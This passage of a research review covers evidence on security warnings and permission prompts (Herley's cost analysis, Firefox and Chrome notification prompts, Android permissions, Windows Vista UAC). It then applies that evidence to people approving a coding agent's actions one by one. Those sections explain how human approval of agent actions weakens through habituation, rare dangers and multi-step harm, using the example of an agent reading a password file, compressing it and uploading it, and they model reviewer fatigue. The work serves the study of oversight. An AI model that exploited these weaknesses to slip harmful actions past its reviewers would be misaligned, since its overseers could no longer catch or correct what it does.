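0.0037 × 10 hours × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year.

If inspecting addresses takes one minute a day, it takes 365 minutes a year. Even if it prevented all phishing, it would take users 164 times as much time as it saved. Herley also converts this into money, valuing an hour at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50. An hour from each of the 180 million adults online in the United States is then worth $2.6 billion. At that rate, a minute a day costs $15.9 billion a year, to prevent about $96 million worth of lost time.

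Spending one minute a day on the advice would be worthwhile only if the average victim lost more than 1,600 hours, so the result does not depend on the exact loss. It depends much more on the figure of one minute a day, which is Herley's own assumption. Advice that removed the whole risk of phishing would be worth following only if it took less than about 0.36 seconds a day, or less than about 0.18 seconds if it halved the risk.

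Herley thinks no better of certificate warnings. He could find no evidence that one had ever saved anyone from harm, and he treats practically all of them as false alarms. Phishing sites rarely used certificates in 2009, because a site without one triggered no warning. Felt, in *Improving SSL warnings*, lists everyday causes of false alarms: computers with the wrong date, antivirus software, school and employer networks, and the login pages of public Wi-Fi. Sunshine and colleagues found that faulty setup triggered false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular sites that used encryption.

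The same reasoning applies to a single warning or approval prompt. If reading a warning takes 10 seconds and a successful attack loses the user 10 hours, reading saves time only if it prevents an attack more than once in 3,600 warnings. Certificate warnings may well fall short of that rate if almost all of them are false alarms. Malware and phishing warnings easily exceed it, because nearly all of them are correct. This difference fits the field data, in which users overrode far more certificate warnings than malware and phishing warnings.

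That fit doesn't show that users calculate. They don't know the base rate, and Herley himself describes the calculation as implicit. People can learn from experience that certificate warnings come to nothing, and from then on click without thinking. This habit would look the same in a log as a deliberate choice, but during a real attack, someone weighing the risks would respond to signs of unusual danger that someone clicking out of habit would miss. Ignoring warnings can therefore be rational on average and still fail in the cases for which the warnings exist.

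A second objection is that attacks are rare partly because of the warnings, so the low rate can't show what would happen without them. Herley notes that attackers avoided certificates because a warning might have put victims off. In that case the warnings helped by making one form of attack less attractive, even though no user could point to an occasion when a warning had saved them. If everyone ignored certificate warnings, attackers would have less reason to avoid triggering them. Herley accepts that certificates remain necessary.

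The averages also hide large differences between people. In Herley's examples, US banks refund nearly all stolen money, so customers lose mainly time, but a journalist whose source is exposed gets no refund. At work, as with approval prompts, the loss may fall on the employer instead of the person who saved time by ignoring the warning. Herley counts banks' losses as well as users' when he compares the direct losses from phishing with effort, so this last objection is weaker against his main example than against a general rule of ignoring warnings.

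Herley's argument is strongest against advice that demands constant vigilance. A warning that appears only on a known phishing site takes a few seconds a year, and he says that measures aimed at people actually at risk do much more good for the effort they require. So designers should interrupt users rarely, and only with accurate warnings.

### Requests to send notifications

Websites can ask for permission to send notifications, short messages that appear even after the user has left the site. Many sites ask as soon as the page opens, before visitors can tell whether they want any. This is a runtime permission, and granting it mostly leads to annoyance, though some sites use notifications for scams.

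*Restricting Notification Permission Prompts in Firefox*, published by Mozilla in 2019, reports that Firefox 63 showed 1.45 billion notification permission prompts in one month, of which users accepted 23.66 million, or 1.6%. Earlier that year, Mozilla had reported on 18 million notification prompts in the beta version of Firefox. Users accepted fewer than 3% of these and immediately left the site after almost 19%, but they accepted about 85% of requests for the camera or microphone.

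A camera request usually follows something the user has just done, such as joining a video call, and refusing it would defeat the purpose. A notification request that appears when the user arrives at a site is unrelated to their task. The figures can't separate the effect of timing from that of usefulness, but they do show that people don't habitually say yes to every dialog. People habitually choose the answer that clears the dialog with the least trouble, which means proceeding to the site after a certificate warning and refusing or ignoring a notification request.

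Mozilla responded by requiring a click or key press on the page before a site could show the full prompt. From Firefox 72 on, a site that asked without one got only a small icon in the address bar, which users could click to see the prompt. Google later tied requests more closely to users' actions by embedding permission controls in web pages.

In February 2020, Chrome 80 introduced a less intrusive notification prompt for users who usually refused such requests and for sites whose requests most visitors turned down. *Shhh...be quiet!* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021) reports that notification requests made up 74% of all Chrome's permission prompts. Users granted 10% of them on desktop and 21% on Android, the lowest rates for any permission.

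The researchers compared the quiet and ordinary prompts among more than 40 million users, who saw over 100 million prompts on more than 70,000 websites. The quiet version cut unnecessary actions, such as dismissing an unwanted request, by up to 30%, and changed the grant rate by less than 5%. Most people who wanted notifications therefore still allowed them, while many others no longer had to deal with the request.

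Past refusals are a crude guide to what someone wants on a particular site, so Google next trained a model to predict the answer. It runs on the user's own device and quiets a prompt if the user seems unlikely to grant it. Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024) evaluated the model in *Don't Interrupt Me*, using more than 20 million prompts. Users granted less than 1% of the requests it quieted. For notifications, it identified 96% of the requests that users would not grant. In a survey of 13,100 people from 156 countries, respondents often found the quieting helpful, and most felt little unease about it.

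The precision is less remarkable than it sounds, because people refuse most notification requests anyway. At the 2021 grant rates, a rule that quieted every request would have been right 90% of the time on desktop computers and 79% on Android. A quiet prompt is also easier to overlook, so fewer people will accept it, which makes the prediction look correct whether or not it was. Only a comparison group that still sees the ordinary prompt can show how many requests users would have granted.

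People may stop wanting a permission they have granted. In October 2025, Google said that Chrome users interacted with fewer than 1% of all notifications, and announced that the browwould withdraw notification permission from sites whose notifications a user had been ignoring. People can read a notification without clicking on it, so the 1% understates how many are useful.

If the prediction model wrongly quiets a request, the default is safe, since the site gets no permission and the user only misses some notifications until they click on the icon. But the model learns which requests people tend to grant, which may not be safe. A scam site with a persuasive request could have a high predicted grant rate, and the browser would then show its prompt in full.

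## Did asking at the moment of use work better than asking at installation on Android?

Runtime prompts let Android users refuse one kind of data and still keep the app, and people used that choice selectively, denying about one request in six. But many still didn't know what they were granting, and a single answer still covered many later accesses that they never saw. It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the timing of the question, because refusing no longer meant giving up the app.

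### From one list to separate prompts

Early versions of Android asked users to approve all of an app's permissions before installing it. After pressing "Download", the user saw a page listing the permissions and could accept them all or cancel. Each entry had a large category heading, such as "Services that cost you money", with a small label below it for the specific permission, such as "directly call phone numbers". Users had to tap an entry to see a fuller explanation. Android did not ask again when the app later used a permission.

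Google considered habituation when it chose this design. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) quotes its reasoning that over-prompting leads users to say "OK" to any dialog. Showing a single list of permissions per app seemed to avoid that.

Android 6, released in 2015, replaced the list with runtime permissions for sensitive data such as location, contacts and the microphone. An app has no access to this data until the user agrees, and the user can change any answer later in the settings. Apple's iOS already asked on first use. Asking at the moment of use is meant to help people see why an app wants access. When someone taps "find me" on a map and the app asks for their location, the reason is fairly obvious. But the developer decides when the prompt appears, so an app can ask for everything the first time it opens.

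### What people did with the install-time list

Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users in September 2011 and asked what they had looked at before their last download. Only 17.5% ticked "permissions". A month later, the researchers watched 25 people in a laboratory install a coupon app on their own phones, then asked what the previous page had shown. Of the 24 people in this part of the analysis, 4 had looked at the permissions, 10 had not looked but knew the page listed them, and 10 did not know that it did. The share who looked was about 17% in both studies, but the laboratory figure is based on only four people who looked, and its 95% confidence interval is 5% to 37%.

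Three of the people who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. That sounds like habituation, since about 90% of apps showed such a list. Habituation is a less obvious explanation for the ten who had never noticed the permissions, two of whom had mistaken the page for legal terms.

Understanding was worse than attention. In the survey, 302 people each answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows. Eight of them (2.6%) got all three right, and the average score was 21%. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, though 53% of answers contained at least one correct option. The category headings misled many people. The permission to call phone numbers appeared under a heading about services that cost money. Of those who answered the question about it, 35% knew that it let an app place calls, but 32% thought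 it let the app charge their credit card.

In the laboratory, Felt and colleagues had participants read the permissions of an app they already used and asked whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. To see that the app could not, a person had to know that Android had a separate permission for sending texts and that this app lacked it. One participant who had done some Android programming answered incorrectly because they did not know this.

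In the survey, 56.7% of respondents said they had decided against an app at least once because of its permissions. In the laboratory, the researchers also asked which app it was and what the person had objected to, and only 5 of 25 people (20%) could give details. The lower figure is more credible because the survey respondents had just taken a quiz on permissions and the two "yes" options were at the top of the list. Two of the five people who gave details had scored very poorly on comprehension, so they had acted on permissions without understanding them. Only 2 of the 25 had paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and at some point canceled an installation because of them.

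An install-time list can work better than this. Students in the app-store experiment at first refused most risky apps from such a list, but they knew exactly which permissions to refuse. Ordinary Android users had no such rule. Felt and colleagues saw some hope in the minority who understood permissions, because they could warn others in user reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read before installing.

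### What apps did out of sight

Even a careful reader of the list could not tell when or how often an app would use a permission. To measure how apps used permissions, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android to use as their own for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources, more than 100,000 per person per day. Many were trivial, such as checking for a network connection. For 75% of the requests, the user had no sign that the app was running. The screen was off for 60% of all requests, and most of the other hidden requests came from background services.

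Android showed an icon when an app read the GPS sensor, but apps usually got the location in other ways, such as from nearby Wi-Fi networks or a position the phone had already stored, so the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

At the end of the week, Wijesekera and colleagues showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions, and asked whether they would have blocked it. Participants would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. In about half of the 149 cases, they thought the app did not need the data for what it did, and in about a third, they considered the data private. They would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could see or hear running and 43% of the rest.

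The 35% probably overstates what people would refuse in practice, because blocking a real request may disable a feature, while saying "block" in a survey has no consequences. The gap between visible and hidden use, which an install-time list cannot show, is more informative because the same people answered the same question about both.

### A prompt for every access

We can work out from the logs what asking every time would involve. Wijesekera and colleagues give these daily averages per person for the 12 sensitive permissions. Many of the requests revealed nothing personal, for instance when an app only checked whether Wi-Fi was on.

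| Data or action | All requests | Requests that exposed data | Of these, while the app was visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 10,960 | 4,639 | 758 |
| Reading text messages | 611 | 450 | 378 |
| Sending text messages | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Browser history | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| Total | 11,598 | 5,111 | 1,155 |

If Android phones showed a prompt for every request that exposed data, users would see 5,111 prompts a day, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. At 15 seconds each, reading them would take 21 hours. Even tapping "Allow" after two seconds each time would take almost three hours. If the phone showed prompts only while the app was visible, there would be 1,155 a day, or one every 50 seconds of a 16-hour day, and reading them would take nearly five hours.

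Developers wrote these apps when they could use their permissions without interrupting or notifying the user. If every use had triggered a dialog, developers would have found ways to use permissions less often. But even a hundredfold reduction would leave about 50 prompts a day.

Asking only on first use reduces the prompts to a number people can handle. Wijesekera and colleagues calculated that participants would have seen an average of 29 prompts in the week if the phone had asked once for each combination of app, permission and visibility, and only when data was about to be exposed. Another 7 would have appeared while nobody was using the phone. Judging by the app-store experiment, 29 prompts are enough to cause some habituation, but the number should drop after the first week as fewer combinations are new.

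The drawback is that each of the 36 answers would have had to cover about 1,000 accesses, since apps exposed data about 36,000 times per person over the week (7 × 5,111).

A person's first answer turned out to be a poor guide to the next. In cases where the survey happened to ask a participant twice about the same app and the same permission, the two answers agreed 51.3% of the time. If people had blocked 35% of requests at random, agreement would have been slightly higher:

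0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545, or 54.5%.

When the app's visibility was also the same both times, agreement rose to 83.5%. These percentages come from a small survey of hypothetical choices, but they suggest that people reacted more to the situation than to the app's name or the type of data. Android 6 did not distinguish between situations, so a user who allowed an app to read their location while they were looking at a map also allowed it to do so at night with the screen off.

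### How people answer runtime prompts

Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), studied 157 people in the United States for six weeks on their own phones. A research app asked for their reasons shortly after they had allowed or refused a permission. They allowed 84% of requests, and about half of them (49%) refused at least one. They could tick several reasons for each decision, and these are some of the most common, along with the wish to be rid of the prompt:

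| Reason for allowing | Share of grants | Reason for refusing | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted a feature that needs the permission | 68% | Thought the app shouldn't need it | 41% |
| Trusted the developer | 32% | Expected the app to work without it | 40% |
| Thought the app wouldn't work otherwise | 24% | Could always grant it later | 40% |
| Had nothing to hide | 18% | Did not use the feature | 35% |
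| Wanted the permission screen to go away | 10% | Wanted the permission screen to go away | 13% |

Most of these reasons concern what the app does and whether the permission fits. Few people admitted to just clearing the screen, but as with the surveys about browser warnings, such answers can't be used to tell who tapped without reading, so the 10% is best read as a minimum.

Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android*, found almost the same refusal rate, 16.7% of requests, in a much larger group. The study followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days each in 2019 and 2020, and recorded 36,152 decisions. The refusal rate varied by permission, from 12% for storage to 30% for the microphone, and by country or region, from 12% in the United States to 25% in Argentina and 33% among a small group in Hong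 Kong.

People refused 26.9% of the requests they said they had not expected and 12.2% of those they said they had. Someone who allows everything by reflex would show no such gap. Part of the gap may come from the order of the questions. People answered the prompt before saying whether they had expected it, and a person who has just refused a request may be readier to call it a surprise. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by also asking about expectations at installation, before any prompt had appeared. By that measure the gap was smaller, with people refusing 14.2% of unexpected requests and 10.2% of expected ones. But people were bad at guessing what a new app would ask for, and most of the permissions they expected were never requested. That is an argument for asking for permission later, when people have at least seen the app at work.

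Nobody planted dangerous requests in either study or checked which apps misused the data, so the results don't show how often users detected dangerous requests. The field data do show that users were selective, since their answers varied with the data, the app and their expectations.

### Timing and explanations

Developers can add a screen that explains a request before the system's prompt appears. Cao and colleagues found such explanations in 15% of apps. Participants refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those that didn't, and the difference remained when the researchers controlled for country, type of permission and other factors.

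That comparison has a serious flaw, which the paper itself describes. Many explanation screens have a "Not now" button. If the user taps it, the app may never bring up the system's prompt, and the refusal is then missing from the count. The researchers went through the English-language messages and found 540 such refusals. The 7.1% is based on 1,804 explained requests, so about 128 of those ended in a refusal. Adding the 540 gives

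(128 + 540) / (1,804 + 540) = 28%.

On this count, people refused explained requests almost twice as often as unexplained ones. The count is rough, because one person may have tapped "Not now" several times and some of the messages were requests from web pages in a browser, and it doesn't prove that explanations put people off. But the lower refusal rate could simply be due to people who meant to refuse having already done so on the previous screen.

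An experiment can avoid this problem by controlling what each person sees. Mobile platforms leave the timing and explanation of permission requests to the developer. In *Explanation Beats Context* (2021), Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues compared different timings, with and without stated reasons, by having 473 people online use mock-up apps drawn from 120 variations of 30 apps. They found that stated reasons had a stronger effect when they appeared upfront, and that timing mattered less when a reason was present.

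This fits the idea that asking at the moment of use helps mainly by showing people why the app needs the permission. If the app explains the reason in words, the timing matters less. An upfront request with an explanation may therefore provide some of the benefit of a runtime prompt. The mock-ups kept the apps constant, which no field study could do, but participants weren't risking their own data or trying to get on with using the app.

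A larger worry is that the developer, who wants the permission, also writes the explanation and can phrase it to get approval. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the stated purposes were incorrect. *The Power of Words* (2025), which examined 720 sentences and 428 screenshots of explanations from leading apps, describes developers as free to design and word them as they like. If an explanation makes people equally willing to trust an honest app and a greedy one, it raises the approval rate without improving the detection rate. Researchers would have to compare the effects of true and false explanations to find out whether explanations improve detection or only raise approval.

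### After the permission is granted

Bonné and colleagues asked people right after each grant whether they minded giving the app access. In 10% of cases, they did. At the end of the six weeks, the researchers asked how comfortable people would be with particular apps having data that those apps already had permission to access. In 29% of cases, people answered "not at all comfortable".

The later questions covered a different set of grants, some from before the study, and were more concrete, so the 19% figure doesn't measure how often people changed their minds. For example, the questions asked about pictures on the phone instead of "storage". Bonné and colleagues suggest that someone may think the storage permission lets an app save files and realize only from the question that it also lets the app see their photos. Discomfort was highest for storage, which Cao's participants refused least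 often of all the common permissions. This contrast is some of the best evidence that people still understood permissions poorly under runtime prompts, although neither study repeated the 2011 quiz.

People can change their permission decisions later in the settings, and many count on it. The option to grant a permission later was the most common reason for refusing in Cao's study and among the top three in Bonné's. People in Cao's study made 8% of their decisions in the settings, and 40% of those decisions withdrew an earlier grant. That comes to about 1,160 withdrawals in a month among 1,719 people, or one for every 26 grants.

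Android 10 added an option to let an app read the location only while the app was in use. About 11% of Cao's participants had that version. They chose this option for two thirds of their location grants, but refused requests about as often as people with older versions (17% and 15%). So the new option mostly replaced full grants rather than refusals. It addresses the difference between visible and hidden use that Wijesekera's participants cared about, without requiring an extra prompt.

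Android 11 added one-time grants for location, microphone and camera access. Cao's participants said they would have preferred a temporary grant in 24% of the cases in which they allowed a permission, and more often when they felt uneasy about allowing it. The study ended before Android 11 came out, so the figure reflects stated preferences rather than actual choices.

One-time grants solve the problem of later use by prompting the user again. Cao's participants granted about 17.5 permissions each in a month. If 24% of those had been one-time grants, for apps opened once a day, about 4 prompts per person would have become about 126 over 30 days. Users who pick the cautious option therefore see the most dialogs and have the most opportunity to get used to them.

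Android 11 also began to automatically withdraw sensitive permissions from apps that the user had not opened for a few months. This adds no prompts, and users can grant the permission again if they return to the app. It does not restrict a weather app that someone opens every morning and that reads their location all day. How much it protects users depends on how much data forgotten apps collect, and a one-week log like Wijesekera's is too short to measure that.

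### Why the before-and-after comparison is weak

In 2011, 20% of laboratory participants could describe an installation they had ever canceled because of permissions. In 2017, 49% of participants refused at least one permission within six weeks. The field data can't show how much of this difference came from the timing of the prompt, because Android 6 also changed what users lost by refusing. Canceling an installation meant giving up the whole app, while refusing a runtime permission usually disables one feature, which the user can restore later. People would probably have refused more often under the old design too if they could have unticked single permissions in the list.

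Another comparison points the other way. Wijesekera's participants wanted to block 35% of requests, while Bonné's refused 16%. Bonné and colleagues cautiously suggest that people may have become more comfortable granting permissions, but the difference in method could explain the gap just as well. Wijesekera's participants made hypothetical choices about any use of a permission, and 180 of the 423 requests came from apps they could not see. Bonné's participants made real choices, nearly all at a prompt in an app they were using.

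Runtime prompts may also have made permissions less important when people choose an app. Bonné's participants named permissions as a factor in only 5% of installations, while 17.5% of Felt's respondents had looked at them. The two percentages don't measure a decline, because people can look at permissions without being influenced by them. But the old list appeared when users could easily pick a different app, whereas a runtime prompt appears after they have installed the app and want something from it.

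The apps and their users changed as well. Once people could refuse single permissions, developers had a reason to drop requests that were hard to justify. If they did, approving a larger share of the rest would be sensible. By 2020, many people had been answering such prompts for years. The samples also differed. Felt's laboratory group came from one part of California, Bonné's from a Google database of volunteers, and Cao's from people who clicked on an advertisement and agreed to install an app that tracked their decisions. More than half of those who joined Cao's study left before its 30 days ended.

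Felt and colleagues had advised against letting people refuse permissions one by one until they understood them better, because it would make the interface more complex without giving users more control. The later studies only partly support this advice. People did misunderstand storage permissions, but they could often make a reasonable choice by asking whether the app needed the data for what they were doing, which takes much less knowledge than judging what could go wrong. That shortcut works when the request is out of place, such as when a flashlight app requests the user's contacts. It doesn't protect against an app that has a good reason to request data and then uses it for something else.

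## What do these findings predict for someone approving an agent's actions one by one?

The studies of phones and browsers suggest that a person who approves an agent's actions one at a time will miss most of the rare dangerous ones, and will miss more as the prompts add up. This is an inference, because an agent's prompts differ in important ways from those on phones and browsers. The closest desktop precedent is Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, which interrupted people to ask them to approve actions they had usually started themselves.

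### User Account Control in Windows Vista

Most people used earlier versions of Windows from an administrator account, so any program they ran could change the whole system. Vista's User Account Control (UAC) gave programs limited rights even when an administrator ran them. If a program needed more, Windows switched the screen to a protected mode that other programs could not imitate and displayed an approval prompt. Administrators only had to click to approve, while people with standard accounts needed an administrator's password.

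In October 2008, Fathi, the vice president in charge of the core of Windows, published data on these prompts in *User Account Control*, a post on Microsoft's blog about the making of Windows 7. The data came from users who had agreed to share it.

| | Early Vista | Later, up to August 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Different programs and tasks that caused prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
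| Windows components among the 50 most frequent causes | 17 | 29 |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |

A session lasted from logging on to logging off, or 24 hours at most. Fathi does not say how many prompts a session contained. If prompts had come independently at a steady rate, the average would have been −ln(1 − 0.50) = 0.69 per session at first and 0.40 later. Prompts tend to come in bursts, so the real averages were higher. Vista's users complained bitterly, even though they probably saw far fewer prompts than an agent produces if it asks before every command.

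The number of programs that caused prompts fell by 78%, largely because software makers rewrote programs that had demanded administrator rights without needing them. UAC therefore improved security even where nobody read the dialog. Fathi points out that sessions with a prompt also became less common because people install more software and change more settings when a computer is new.

The approval rate didn't fall as prompts became rarer. Most people had probably just started the program in question, so approving was usually right, though Fathi worried that they were approving out of habit. A laboratory study at Microsoft provides stronger evidence of inattention. Only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a UAC dialog, and some did not remember seeing one. With new designs, 83% could explain the dialog. Fathi doesn't report how many people took part or whether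 the better-informed ones refused more harmful programs.

Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) combined a user study with interviews in *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* All 45 participants used an administrator account, and 91% didn't know the benefits of an account with fewer rights. The researchers concluded that 69% did not apply UAC correctly. Together with Microsoft's 13%, this suggests that many people answered UAC prompts without understanding their purpose.

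Windows itself caused about 40% of UAC prompts, so Microsoft could remove many of them. Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* describes how Windows 7 merged duplicate prompts, such as those for file operations and for installers run from Internet Explorer. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, Windows 7 by default prompted users when a program tried to change the computer but not when they changed Windows settings themselves. Microsoft put the overall reduction at about 29% (De Maesschalck, 2009, *Microsoft: Windows 7 to be 29 percent less annoying*). The new default depends on distinguishing the user's actions from a program's, which is much harder when the program is an agent following the user's instructions.

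### How an agent's prompts differ

Students in the app-store experiment saw fewer than five warnings a weekday, while a single coding task may set off dozens of prompts. Among students whose warnings never changed, the odds of refusing something dangerous halved every 26 prompts. At that rate, a developer's odds could halve in a morning. Nobody has shown that this rate applies to agents, but other research supports the idea that people pay less attention to prompts they see more often. Vance and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that showed people a dialog at four frequencies. Showing it more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to a third.

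The command in an approval prompt varies while the dialog around it stays the same. The lists in the app store's fixed warnings varied too, but they drew on just 17 permissions, 13 harmless and 4 risky, so a student only had to look for four familiar phrases. A developer may have to notice that one wrong folder name makes a command they have never seen before dangerous. Vance and colleagues note that people in the 2009 certificate experiment remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and applied the same answer to new ones, even when the risk had changed.

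Many users of coding agents are experts who can read the commands. This should help them detect dangers if they look, but they may not. Browser users with more technical skill overrode more warnings, and Fathi reports that some of Vista's power users turned UAC off.

With agents, harm can also build up over several steps that look harmless one by one. An agent might read a file of passwords, compress the folder that contains it and upload the folder to a server. If all three steps are necessary for the harm, the user has three chances to stop it. A user who has an independent 20% chance of refusing each step stops the sequence 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). But if each step looks routine and the user refuses only 1% of routine requests, the user stops it only 3% of the time. Prompts for single actions protect against such a sequence only if the user remembers the earlier steps or the prompt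 shows them.

Finally, refusing an agent's request holds up the user's own task. A Firefox user who refused notifications could keep reading the page, but a developer who refuses a command may have to explain what to do instead, or answer another prompt when the agent tries a different approach. Approving is usually the quickest way back to work, which should raise approval rates whether or not people are paying attention.

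### What happens when dangers are rare

Risky permissions appeared in 37% of the warnings in the app-store experiment. The share of agents' requests that are risky is unknown, but in ordinary use it is probably far below 1%. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested how rarity affects detection by giving participants simulated office work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of emails. Accuracy declined logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the attack rate lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

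This suggests that detection will be worse when people approve agents' actions than in the app store, other things being equal, but it doesn't show how much worse. The curve must flatten out before accuracy reaches zero, and three attack rates are too few to show where. Each person in the 1% group also saw only about three attacks.

Some missed dangers can result from sound judgment. Suppose a user has read a request and finds it somewhat suspicious. Let *E* be how many times likelier a dangerous request is to look this way than a harmless one, *F* the cost of refusing a harmless request and *M* the cost of approving a dangerous one. With *b* as the base rate, refusing is worthwhile if

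*E* > [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × (*F* / *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *E* has to exceed 1.7 to justify refusing when 37% of requests are dangerous, and 499 when 0.2% are. If approving a dangerous request is 500 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the threshold at 0.2% falls to about 1, so the user should refuse on slight suspicion. However, Sawyer and Hancock describe a reduced ability to detect and respond to rare dangers, beyond what their low frequency would explain.

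They call one consequence the "prevalence paradox": as software filters out more attacks, people become more likely to miss those that remain. Whether more attacks succeed overall depends on how many the filter removes. Suppose that without a filter, people catch 80% of dangerous requests, so 20% get through. If a filter removes half of the dangerous requests and people then catch only half of the rest, 25% of the original number get through. If the filter removes 90%, at most 10% get through, even if people catch none of the rest.

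Removing harmless prompts has the opposite effect. If 2 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous and allow-rules remove 900 harmless ones, the share of dangerous prompts rises from 0.2% to 2%. The paradox is therefore a reason to ask about fewer harmless actions, provided the allow-rules don't also let dangerous ones through.

The pace of work also matters. In research on computer defense, Sawyer's *Cyber Vigilance* found that people performed worse when signals were rarer and when events came faster. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* describes one such task, in which people watched a display of network traffic for new entries whose address and port matched an entry already on the screen. An agent can produce both rare signals and fast events, but an approval prompt waits for an answer, while network traffic keeps coming. Users can therefore slow down, though this delays their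 work.

### Attention as a shared stock

Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, treat attention as a scarce resource that many programs draw on. They argue that every false alarm or unnecessary question leaves less attention for everything else that needs it. Economists call this a negative externality: the developer who adds a prompt bears little of the harm, so developers as a group ask too many questions. One remedy the paper discusses is a tax on the use of attention, like a tax on pollution.

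A user willing to spend 30 minutes a day on prompts can give each one 15 seconds if there are 120, but less than four seconds if there are 480. At that volume, the one prompt about a customer database gets no more time than any other, unless the user can tell at a glance that it matters.

In Windows Vista, Internet Explorer showed a security dialog before running a downloaded program, and User Account Control often showed another immediately afterward. Each dialog had a purpose, but the user had to answer twice for one decision. The same thing can happen with agents if the host asks for permission to call a tool and the tool's server then asks for confirmation.

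Users can vary how much attention they give to prompts, and by Herley's reasoning they read more when reading is likely to benefit them. If a host drops half of its prompts at random, the proportion of harmful requests stays the same. Users with a fixed amount of attention would spend twice as long on each remaining prompt, but users who read only when they expect to benefit would have no new reason to read more.

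### A model of asking too much

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how many of an agent's actions a program should pass to a reviewer who tires. It is a model, not a study of people. The program gives each of 125 coding actions a risk score and either allows the action or passes it on (escalates it). After ℓ reviews, the simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

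*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of reviews before tiredness sets in. If *C* is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review, and from the 65th on catches only one danger in five. Turan varied the risk score at which the program escalates an action and calculated the share of dangerous actions that got through. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the share caught:

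| Reviews before tiring (*C*) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangers caught at that share | Dangers caught if every action is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 44% | 31% |
| 25 | 64% | 58% | 43% |
| 50 | 72% | 78% | 61% |

In every case, the simulated reviewer catches more when it sees fewer actions. Turan acknowledges that this follows directly from the assumption that reliability falls with each review. Nobody has fitted the formula to real reviewers, and it leaves out that they make mistakes even when fresh and may recover during a break.

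The result also depends on whether the program can sort actions by risk. If it chose at random which actions to escalate, asking less often would never help in this model, because even the most tired reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions and the program catches none of those it allows without asking. So the model supports dropping prompts only for actions that are safer than the rest.

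The mix of actions was also unusual. Turan labeled 31 actions to be blocked and 52 as needing approval, and counted both groups as dangerous, so 66% of the actions counted as dangerous. The best escalation rate for an ordinary day's work could be very different from 64%.

### Five predictions

Testing most of these predictions requires planted dangers, such as harmless imitations of an attack among an agent's real actions.

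1. Detection falls over a session. People should refuse fewer planted dangers late in a long session than early in it, and partly recover after a break. Detection that stays level or rises over hundreds of prompts would count against this, as long as the study is large enough to notice a fall. Distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 60% takes about 80 dangerous requests at each stage (for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result). The evidence from related tasks is incomplete. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* concludes that declining vigilance may make people easier to deceive, but that more research is needed.

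2. Reviewers miss most of the rare dangers. When at most 1% of requests are dangerous, people should refuse fewer than half of those, and a smaller share than when 20% are dangerous. A detection rate well above half would refute the first claim, and equal detection at both base rates would refute the second. This is expensive to test, because planting many dangers makes them less rare. At 0.2%, a session of 200 prompts has only a 33% chance of containing any, and 80 dangers would take about 40,000 prompts.

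3. Users seek permanent grants. The more prompts people have answered, the more often they should choose "always allow" or turn prompts off, as some of Vista's power users did. The Android evidence is mixed, since many people chose to share their location only while using an app, but that option did not cost them any extra prompts. If experienced users kept choosing "allow once" when a permanent grant was just as easy to select, the prediction would be wrong. Researchers would have to keep the default the same throughout, because people often accept whatever is already selected.

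4. Fewer and weightier questions get more scrutiny. If a host asks only about actions with serious consequences, users should spend longer on each prompt and refuse more of the dangerous ones than users who see those same requests among hundreds of routine ones. Equal or lower detection in the group with fewer prompts would count against this. A further group, whose host drops prompts at random, would show whether the smaller number alone helps or whether the remaining questions must also matter more. Vista's approval rate, which rose slightly as prompts became rarer, offers no support, but it says little about detection.

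5. Informative prompts get more selective answers. A prompt that explains what an action will do should widen the gap between the share of dangerous requests that people refuse and the share of harmless ones. If refusals rose from 40% to 60% for dangerous requests and from 5% to 25% for harmless ones, the gap would stay at 35 points, and the prompt would have made people warier without making them more selective. That result would count against the prediction, as would an explanation that made people approve more of both. The source of the explanation matters here, because text written by the agent could be wrong in the same way as the action it describes.

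## How do people respond to the approval prompts of coding agents?

People approve nearly all of the prompts that coding agents show them. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands among the prompts in a coding study, people approved most of those too, and only about one in seven people refused. Approval rates from everyday use fit this result but can't confirm it, because nobody knows how many of those requests were dangerous.

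Most of the data are about Claude Code. In its Manual mode, the user has to approve most steps that would change a file, use the command line or go online, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In Auto mode, a second model reviews these steps instead.

### One dangerous command per session

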